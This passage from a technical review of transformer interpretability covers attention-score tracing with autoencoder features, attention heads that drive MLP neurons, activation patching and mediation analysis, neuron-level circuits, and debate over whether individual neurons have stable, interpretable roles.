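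score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ aₙ (W_Q fₘ) · (W_K fₙ) / √d + terms with a bias or an error

Here m runs over the features at the query position, n runs over those at the key position, and d is the length of a query. Kamath and colleagues use a linear approximation to absorb the normalisation into the feature vectors, then list the pairs by size.

Unlike a list of 64 coordinate products, this list describes both tokens in terms a person can understand and does not depend on the head's axes. In one of the examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two groups of heads that compare the stated colour with the banana directly. They found no clear evidence that the model works out the banana's colour first and then compares.

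In the first group, which Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, a "yellow" feature at the query paired with a "banana" feature at the key raises the attention score, while "red" paired with "banana" lowers it. These effects are reversed in the second group, the discordance heads. The first group therefore signals a plausible property, and the second signals a mismatch. To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the query input of these heads, leaving the word "yellow" in the question. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to no. The same heads appear to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

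The method requires a trained autoencoder for every layer, and whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct goes into the error terms. In a multiple-choice example, these errors kept Kamath and colleagues from learning how the feature for a correct answer arose. The method also explains scores, not attention weights, and finding the features that lower the scores of competing tokens still takes manual inspection. Finally, a feature isn't a unit of the model, so to change it by changing neurons, one would first have to find which neurons' output vectors add up to it.

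Related methods reduce some of these drawbacks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average and a token-specific part, which gives the attention score four terms. The two terms with the average key are the same for every key, so they do not affect the attention weights. Of the other two, one shows which tokens a head attends to more whatever the query, much like the query-bias term in GPT-2, and the other shows which combinations of query and key attract attention. In one example, one pair of features was much stronger than any other, so a short list of pairs may often be enough.

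*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the feature pairs from the weights alone. It identifies features that direct a head's attention to a few others and features that attract attention from many. But to do so it applies one softmax over all features in the dictionary, whereas in real text the softmax is over tokens, each with several active features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching query and key features without training an autoencoder.

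Another approach is to decompose the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, trained so that as few as possible matter for any one input. Decomposing a head's query and key matrices this way turns each attention score into a sum over pairs of pieces, one from each matrix. A four-layer model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 pieces overall and an average of 205 per token. When run on only the pieces that mattered for each input, the model performed about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training, so the pieces capture a good deal of what the model does but miss much of what it learned later.

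### Heads that switch neurons on

The influence also runs from heads to neurons. Since the residual vector contains the output of every earlier head, each head contributes

(head output) · w_in / σ

to an MLP neuron's input, before the activation function. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used this dot product, without the division, to study next-token neurons. These are neurons whose output vector closely matches one token, so that activating them makes that token more likely.

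For each of 200 such neurons in the last five layers of GPT-2 Large, they collected the 20 of 10,000 prompts that activated it most. They counted a head as active on a prompt if its dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average head's. Some heads were active on only some of a neuron's prompts. One head activated the neuron for "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For the "number" neuron, one head was active for rankings, as in "number one", and another for identification, as in "passport number".

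Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 describe what distinguished the prompts on which each head was active, then use that description to predict whether the head would be active on new prompts. The average score was 0.575, where guessing would give 0.5, so the clear examples are not typical. Switching off a head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active than on prompts where it was not, but the drop was small, possibly because other heads perform the same function or compensate for the missing one. The method is also limited to prompts that strongly activate a neuron, and it shows which head supplied the input but not why that head attended where it did.

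#### Induction heads and confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found a link between heads and neurons that is easy to miss with direct dot products with w_in or the unembedding matrix. They studied what Gurnee and colleagues had named entropy neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. An entropy neuron sits in the last layer and has a long output vector, but the unembedding matrix maps that vector to almost zero, so the neuron barely affects the logits directly. Instead, it makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger σ and shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident, usually without changing its top choice.

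Neuron 2378 in layer 11 of GPT-2 small responds to repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. On the second copy, induction heads can find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it, so the model becomes very confident. The neuron reduces this confidence. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped its activation from rising above its average on the first copy, the entropy of the model's predictions fell by up to 70%.

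To test whether induction heads drive the neuron, Stolfo and colleagues switched off three of them by forcing them to attend only to the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Switching off head 1 in layer 5 (L5H1) clearly reduced the neuron's activation. Switching off L5H5 or L6H9 alone made little difference, but switching off all three heads brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. This is good evidence that the heads affect the neuron, but it doesn't show how, since several layers lie between them. Stolfo and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that the heads produce a general signal that text is repeating.

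#### Neurons that respond to the kind of text

A head whose attention fades slowly can tell a neuron what sort of text it is in. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, analysed six such heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small. At that point the residual stream holds only token and position vectors, so each key splits approximately into a part for content and a part for position. Because softmax exponentiates a sum of the two parts, a token's weight becomes a product:

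weight = position factor × content factor / total for all tokens

The approximation typically put only about 5% of a head's attention on the wrong tokens. The position factor depended little on the attending token, much as in Vig's example.

The total normally makes a head hard to analyse, because it changes with every token. But when a head spreads its attention widely, it averages over many tokens, so its total stays fairly stable from text to text. Gibson measured the total on a single calibration text and treated it as a constant. With a constant total, each word in the vocabulary adds a fixed amount to a neuron's input, scaled by a factor for its position, and one can read those amounts from the weights.

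This revealed hundreds of neurons that respond to the surrounding context. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. Words such as "colour", "Labour" and "whilst" raise its input, and "color", "mom" and "gotten" lower it. The calibration text alone could not have revealed this neuron, because the neuron was not active on it. The median correlation between the estimated and actual input from the six heads, across the neurons found, was 0.95 on 1,000 other texts.

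These neurons matter for Vig's proposal because slowing the fading in these first-layer heads would make the neurons sum over a longer stretch of text, which could affect how the model recognises the kind of text it is processing.

Gibson's estimates are less reliable for texts with an unusual share of common words like "the". For example, the estimates for a neuron that responds to religious text were consistently too low on the Bible. The method has been worked out only for the first layer, and RoPE makes it much harder to apply. In a RoPE model, a head might attend more to one word than another at some distances and less at others, so a word would no longer have a single content factor.

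## Testing whether a traced neuron changes the output

A neuron can redirect a head's attention without changing the text the model produces. Researchers were already arguing about how much can be learned about a model's output from its attention patterns in the year Vig's tool appeared.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many papers of the 2010s highlighted the words that received the most attention and presented them as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*, using recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. In these models, a single attention layer averages the network's vectors for the words, and the model predicts from that average.

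In one example, a model classed a film review as negative and gave much of its attention to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would give the same prediction. They found a set that focused on the word "was". Shuffling the original attention weights at random changed the output probability by a median of only 0.006.

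Jain and Wallace also compared attention with a gradient-based measure of each word's importance. On the text classification tasks, the average rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means identical rankings. In a simpler model that processes each word separately before averaging, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.81. They suspect that the recurrent network causes the difference, because it mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so attention to "was" can still bring in information about "waste". Transformers also mix information between positions, so the same problem arises in every layer of GPT-2 after the first.

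In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. A model learns the component that computes its attention weights together with its other parts, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights freely for each text. An average film review in the data has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so many sets of weights are bound to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can be an explanation even if it is not the only one.

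Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. They succeeded, but the new weights differed less from the original weights than those Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately. The new weights were also often less informative. On film reviews, a simple network that saw each word in isolation had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new weights. On medical records of anaemia, however, the new weights did as well as the original ones.

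Both sides accept that large changes in attention can leave the output as it was, which is the important point for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour. As a useful first check, Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest making all the attention weights equal. On a set of news articles, this lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960, so there was little to gain from studying where that model attended. One could do the same to a single head in GPT-2 before tracing its attention to any neuron.

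*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) still describes the explanatory value of attention as contested, and reports interventions alongside attention statistics. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, review the field's move from looking at attention to removing heads. In one study they describe, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily those that mattered most for performance.

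### Tests in order of cost

The cheapest test of an MLP neuron compares its output vector with the vocabulary. The neuron's direct contribution to the logit of a token t is

activation × (w_out · u_t) / σ

where u_t is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix and σ is the scale of the final normalisation. Ranking all tokens by w_out · u_t shows which ones the neuron promotes, without running the model at all. The same calculation works for heads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) measures what a head adds directly to the logit of the correct answer. This identifies heads that transform the content they attend to, which methods based on attention weights miss.

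This test doesn't measure the effects a neuron has through later layers. A neuron active at an earlier token has no direct effect on the prediction at the last token, because its output can only get there through an attention head. The test would therefore be of little use for studying the layer 0 neurons that might shape Vig's head in layer 1. It also misses the entropy neurons of the last layer, which act through the normalisation.

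Gradient attribution includes the indirect routes. A gradient states how much the output would change per unit of change in an activation, if the change were very small. Multiplying it by the change of interest gives an estimate:

estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × gradient

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that two forward runs of the model and one backward run, which computes the gradients, are enough to estimate the effect of every neuron on a pair of prompts. The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with a neuron's activation, so it can be badly wrong when the activation changes a lot.

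Ablation measures a unit's effect on the output directly, but it takes one run of the model for each unit and text. The result depends on what replaces the activation. Zero is the simplest choice, but some units, such as those with massive activations in Llama 2 7B, carry a constant that later layers rely on. Replacing the activation with its average preserves such constants and removes only what varies between texts. Resampling inserts the unit's activation from another input, which is a realistic value but may carry misleading information.

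Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values for the coordinates of attention heads' outputs. They replaced a random half of the coordinates in Mistral 7B, which normally predicted 60% of next tokens correctly. Accuracy fell to 51% with each coordinate's most common value, 50% with its average, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with values resampled from random or generated text. Since every method replaced the same coordinates, much of the damage from resampling must have come from the inserted values. A large drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the replaced coordinates matter, unless the replacement value is sensible.

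Activation patching makes resampling more precise by using two prompts that differ in one respect. Kramár and colleagues use "City: Barcelona, Country:" and the same prompt with Beijing. Copying a neuron's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run shows how much the answer "Spain" depends on the neuron's response to the city. The method cannot detect what a neuron contributes equally to both prompts. *Deneb-Vritra* also cites evidence that the conclusion can change with the second prompt and the measure of success.

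The direction of copying matters too. If two neurons both carry information about the city, copying one neuron's activation from the Beijing run into the Barcelona run may change little, because the other neuron still indicates Barcelona. Copying the same neuron's activation from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run may still raise the probability of "Spain". The first result suggests the neuron isn't necessary, and the second suggests it is enough to produce some of the effect.

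Testing every neuron this way is rarely practical. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each of which would need its own run. The usual compromise is to rank the combinations using gradients and patch only the top ones. Patching then shows which of these were ranked too high, but it misses any that were ranked too low to be patched.

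### Direct and indirect effects

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), published a year after Vig's visualization tool, returned to the question of cause. It studied how gender bias passes through GPT-2 using mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics. If a drug causes headaches and patients take aspirin for them, the drug affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. Mediation analysis separates these two effects. In a language model, a unit takes the place of the aspirin.

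For the prompt "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When Vig and colleagues replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. They define three effects, each as a proportional change in this ratio:

- **Total effect:** replace "nurse" with "man". Here it is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but give the unit the activation it has when the word is "man".
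- **Direct effect:** replace "nurse" with "man", but hold the unit at the activation it has for "nurse".

Measuring the indirect effect is the same operation as activation patching. The direct effect here includes every path that avoids the chosen unit, so it is broader than the direct contribution to a logit.

#### Results for single coordinates

Vig and colleagues combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. The average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias comes from training. They use "neurons" to mean the entries of the embedding and of each layer's output (residual channels), and they changed these only at the profession word.

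Changing the 4% of channels with the largest individual effects was enough to match the total effect. This is less surprising given that the embedding makes up about 8% of the channels, and replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. More than half of the selected channels came from the embedding and the first layer, so many of them may simply encode which word the model read.

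The individual effects added up to only 4.0, far below the combined effect of 112. Vig and colleagues conclude that the units reinforce one another. Part of the gap could also come from measuring the effect as a ratio. If ten units each independently multiplied the ratio by 1.6, their individual effects of 0.6 would add up to 6, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 110. On a logarithmic scale, the ten effects would add up to the combined effect. Vig and colleagues report that their findings held for other measures of bias, but the example shows why units with small individual effects can have a large combined effect.

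#### Results for attention heads

To test attention, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which GPT-2 could continue with "was caring", which fits the nurse, or "was screaming", which fits the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and recorded the attention weights from that word. They then inserted these weights into the run with "she", one head at a time or several together.

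Changing ten of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and the first six selected were in layers 4 and 5. The heads' individual effects roughly added up to their joint effect, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3% across the five sizes of GPT-2 tested. In all but the smallest model, more of the bias passed through the attention weights than around them.

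One of the three strongest heads, head 10 in layer 5, attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical person. Vig had identified the same head by eye in 2019 as one that links pronouns to people, so visual inspection had found a head that affects the output. The total effect in these sentences was modest, averaging about 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and that average covers only the 87 examples left after Vig and colleagues removed those with negative or very small effects.

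### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues applied attribution to MLP neurons, rather than the residual channels tested in the 2020 study, and asked how few neurons would account for a behaviour. Researchers call such a set of units, with the connections between them, a circuit. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

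There were four kinds of sentence. For each, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts to choose neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They measured behaviour by m, the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they replaced neurons outside it with their average activations and calculated

faithfulness = [m(C only) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

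completeness = [m(all but C) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

where "none" means that every neuron has its average activation, and each m is an average over the test examples. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 4 in the full model and 0 with no neurons. If the circuit alone gives 3.8 and the rest of the model gives 0.2, the faithfulness is 0.95 and the completeness is 0.05. Faithfulness alone would not be enough, since the model might have a second set of neurons that does the same job.

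#### Integrated gradients and RelP

Arora and colleagues first ranked neurons by integrated gradients. If a neuron's activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on its counterpart, then

attribution = (a − a′) × average gradient of m between a′ and a

Averaging the gradients accounts for curvature that a single gradient would miss, but it takes several backward passes (ten in this case) and can be noisy in deep models.

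The alternative, RelP (relevance patching), uses a single gradient from a simplified copy of the model:

attribution = (a − a′) × gradient of m in the simplified model

The simplified copy gives the same output on the prompt, but holds constant the scale in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the nonlinear factor inside Swish when computing gradients. A gated neuron then becomes a product of two linear terms. Gradient-based attribution would assign the full product to each term, counting it twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. Arora and colleagues used the copy only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits in the original model.

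With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Earlier circuit studies had concluded that neurons were a poor basis, but they had mostly used the MLP's output vector, which mixes the neurons together. Even when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients for both, circuits of actual MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the entries of that vector. This fits the argument about privileged bases. Once they used RelP for ranking, neuron circuits were also no larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Neurons also outperformed output entries in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

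Many of the neurons had understandable roles. Middle-layer neurons active at "secretaries" tended to respond to grammatical number. One in layer 17, for example, responded to plural nouns in several languages. Neurons in the last layers were active just before the verb.

The figure of 200 excludes the attention heads, which stayed in place, so the circuit does not account for how information about the subject reaches the verb. The test sentences also followed the same templates as those used for selection. On a separate benchmark that ranks heads and whole MLP layers, RelP only matched the best older gradient method on average, so its advantage may be limited to small units.

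#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues next studied how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model presumably has to get from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. Using RelP, they found 257 neurons with high attributions for this question. Another AI system had written descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital".

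Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if these neurons supplied the state. The model's top answer changed for five of the six groups, all except the one for the general concept of a state. They chose a multiplier for each group, so the experiment shows that a suitable multiplier exists, but not that a person could have predicted it.

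In the most striking result, changing one neuron of the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions about different cities. The experiment used multipliers from 0 to 2. This is much better evidence of a causal role than a description or an attribution score. But the experiment covered only one type of question in one format, and it did not measure what else the change would do to the model.

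### Effects that pass through attention weights

RelP holds attention weights constant, so it credits a neuron for the information that heads carry but not for changing where they attend. A position neuron would get no credit for making attention fade with distance, nor would a deactivation neuron for switching off a head. RelP therefore can't be the only test of Vig's proposal. The omission probably mattered little for subject-verb agreement, because singular and plural versions of a sentence have the same structure and should produce similar attention.

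A neuron's influence on attention therefore has to be tested separately, and path ablation can do this for a single neuron and head. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) uses a method called ACC++, which works backwards from a head that attends to a particular token. It breaks the residual vector at the attending token into the contributions of earlier components. It then looks for signals along the main directions of the head's combined query-key matrix, which do not depend on the axes of the queries and keys, and uses integrated gradients to identify which signals drive the attention score. A further test is needed to show whether the attention affects the output.

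#### When a head is already certain

Ordinary gradients pass through the softmax, but Kramár and colleagues found that they often predict the effect of patching poorly there. Suppose a head chooses between two keys and the first scores 8 higher than the second, so it receives 99.97% of the attention. The softmax is almost flat at that point, so a small change in the score has hardly any effect. If patching the first key lowers its score by 8, its weight falls to 50%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.27 percentage points, nearly 200 times too small.

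Their solution is to recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for what comes after it:

estimated effect = sum over keys of (new weight − old weight) × gradient for that weight

Kramár and colleagues apply this correction, which recomputes the attention weights, to whole queries and keys. In Pythia-12B, an open model, it recovered many important queries and keys that the plain gradient had ranked far too low. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two ordinary runs of the model. For an MLP neuron, one could first calculate how much the neuron shifts a later head's query or key, then recompute the attention weights in the same way.

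#### When effects cancel

The second problem arises when a neuron affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is +1 and its indirect effect is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, which makes the neuron look 20 times less important than it is.

Kramár and colleagues therefore compute the estimate once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. When the blocked layer is on one of the two routes, their effects no longer cancel, so the neuron's estimated effect is larger. On the Barcelona prompt, this greatly improved the ranking of the neurons whose effects the plain gradient had most underestimated. The method requires an extra backward run per layer, and it helps less when averaging over many prompts, since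 effects rarely cancel in the same way on all of them.

Both corrections can still miss units with large effects. As a final check, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the units that ranked too low for individual testing. They compare the subsets that contain a given unit with those that do not, and use the results to set an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect they could have missed. The check assumes that the effects of different units roughly add up. Measuring effects in log probability makes this more plausible, but units that duplicate each other would still violate the assumption.

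### Removing single dimensions of a head's output

*Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice of unit matters in current models. The researchers gave five Qwen and Gemma models a short record with a website's name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They wanted to know which attention heads retrieve the answer, and whether retrieval depends on a single "neuron", meaning one coordinate of a head's output before the matrix that returns it to the residual stream.

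The researchers first removed each head in turn and measured the drop in the log probability of the answer's first token. For the top 50 heads, they also patched activations in both directions between the retrieval question and a question about the website's category. They kept heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than other tasks, and discarded those that responded only to network vocabulary. This left between one and nine heads per model. A second search removed heads in growing groups. The sets it selected shared only 3 to 5 of 20 heads with the first search's longer list, but removing them did equal damage, so several different sets of heads can appear responsible for retrieval.

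Within the selected heads, Kadir and colleagues removed one coordinate at a time to find the most influential. They also ranked the coordinates, without intervening, by how well their values distinguished retrieval from ordinary questions. The two rankings agreed on the top coordinate only in Qwen3.5-4B. In the other four models, the coordinate that best distinguished the two kinds of question was not the one with the largest causal effect.

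They then trained simple classifiers to detect retrieval, either from the most influential coordinate or from the selected heads' full outputs. The table gives the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random retrieval prompt above a random non-retrieval prompt, so 0.5 is chance. The new data consisted of 500 records from a different source and 500 trivia questions.

| Model | One coordinate, original data | One coordinate, new data | Full heads, new data |
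|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 0.422 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 0.463 | 0.971 |

In three models, a coordinate that had scored perfectly or nearly so fell to about chance or below on new data. The full heads held up much better, but in both Gemma models the classifier flagged every retrieval question even when the prompt contained no record, so it was responding partly to the wording. All these scores measure what one can read from a unit, not how much removing it would harm retrieval on the new records.

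Kadir and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-8B spreads the information over most of the 128 coordinates of its one selected head, because the best coordinate did no better than a random one. But the number of coordinates that carry the information depends on the choice of axes. The full-head classifier for this model computes a single weighted sum of the 128 values that separates the original data perfectly. Rotating the head's values to put this sum along one axis would give a single coordinate an AUC of 1.000.

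## Deciding whether a neuron has a stable enough role to act on

Arora and colleagues could switch Llama's answer from "Austin" to "Texas" by changing one MLP neuron, but they tried this on only one type of question. The same neuron may also be active when the model processes recipes or computer code, and someone who wants to change it in a working model needs to know what it does in those cases. In the early 2020s, much of the field concluded that a typical neuron does too many unrelated things to be worth studying alone. Several papers and essays from late 2026 dispute that conclusion.

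### Why researchers turned to learned features

The best-known polysemantic neuron, from an image model, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to understand. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts that Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model in 2023 on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got a 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

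The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across several neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and each concept activates a different pair. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts, and each neuron responds to three of them. This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. If one concept activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4, all four are active. The pairs 1 and 3 plus 2 and 4 would produce the same activity, so later layers cannot distinguish the two cases. But most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network might gain more from the extra concepts than it loses through occasional confusion.

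*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one possible cause of it. For example, two neurons could represent only two concepts, where one concept raises both neurons' activations and the other raises the first neuron's and lowers the second's. Each neuron would then respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons.

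Many neurons seemed to contribute to recalling each fact, so it was also unclear whether changing a few of them could correct a fact.

Sparse autoencoders, which Kamath and colleagues used to trace attention scores, are meant to recover the underlying concepts. An autoencoder approximates a vector x of the model's activations as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature and each f is that feature's activation. There can be many more features than x has entries, but training keeps the number of active ones small. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would learn six features, one for each pair.

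The main drawback of autoencoders is lost accuracy. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a model using an autoencoder's approximation of the residual stream at a single layer usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute, even with the best autoencoders of the time. Tracing a circuit of features requires autoencoders at several layers, which can reduce accuracy further. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training.

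Researchers adopted autoencoders without fully establishing how much clearer their features were than neurons. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) note that earlier work had not quantitatively compared how neurons and features separate concepts by their activations. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* proposes that a basic unit should accurately explain the model's internal activity and keep a clear meaning when the text changes. Neither neurons nor learned features fully met both requirements.

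### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence. Some of it came from the image model InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, without changing the model's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions responded to broader categories and did not mix unrelated things. For example, a neuron in a small model might respond to cars in general, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Superposition would instead predict more arbitrary mixtures in smaller models.

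Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main role, often with small related offshoots, about 7% had two related roles, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring concepts during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that sequence.

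This example also shows why the 90% figure is hard to interpret. Someone who compared only the final texts might count "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated, but would see a single extended role if they had watched the neuron develop. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such judgements and on how many weak activations one includes, and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to write and refine explanations, still treats many neurons as polysemantic and splits their strongest activations into groups by meaning.

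There are also theoretical reasons to expect less superposition in neurons than in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 48 times as many MLP neurons as residual channels, so the stream has much more to compress. Linsefors (2026) makes this argument in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and adds that superposition in both places would create too much interference, which would probably take too many resources to correct. Linsefors also cites the method from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons, though in a model with only four layers.

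#### Activations and descriptions in Qwen

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, made the most detailed measurements in their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP consists of many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert runs on every token.

When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons' influence came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. To learn what these strong activations do, the researchers traced which earlier components caused them and which later components used them, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some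 were still polysemantic.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Finding such passages in ordinary text would be harder, because strong activations are rare. If a neuron fired strongly in one passage in 1,000 and the judging model misclassified 5% of both kinds of passage, it would wrongly flag about 50 passages for every one it correctly found.

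A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the judge estimated its activation at each token, and the researchers replaced the real values with these estimates. This undid 73% of the ablation damage that the best possible replacement could undo. The descriptions therefore capture much of what matters about when and how strongly a neuron fires.

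Plausible descriptions of neurons are weak evidence unless they are tested. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that autoencoders, classifiers trained on activations and even causal analyses can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard analyses of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. One useful control is to describe the neurons of an untrained copy of the same model. If those descriptions scored almost as well as the trained model's, the scores would be little evidence of what the trained neurons had learned.

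### Reading output vectors with the J-lens

One can also study what a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than what makes it fire. The simplest method compares the neuron's output vector directly with the unembedding matrix, but this ignores everything later layers do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to account for those layers.

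A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here each entry shows how much one channel of the final residual vector changes per unit of change in one channel at an earlier layer, if the change is very small. The slopes differ from text to text, so the method averages them over 1,000 prompts and over many pairs of token positions:

J = average of (change in final vector at position t′) / (change in vector at position t)

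where t′ is either t or a later position. There is one such matrix for each layer. To read a neuron, one can multiply its output vector by J and then compare the result with each token's unembedding vector u:

score for a token = u · (J w_out)

The highest-scoring words are those that the output vector makes the model more likely, on average, to produce now or later in the text. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' internals, gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Answering requires the intermediate concept "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer, and the J-lens is designed to reveal such concepts.

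The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so it would be a poor guide to the early neurons that might shape Vig's head. The average is also fragile, because slopes at some positions are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version called the J++ lens that groups similar activations, calculates a separate average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor results. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, predicts that the original lens will be useful, for example as a source of hypotheses about unusual behaviour, but limited.

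#### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used the J-lens to revisit the objections to using neurons for interpretability. In one of their examples, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two contexts have little in common, but in both the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when it fires does not include the name.

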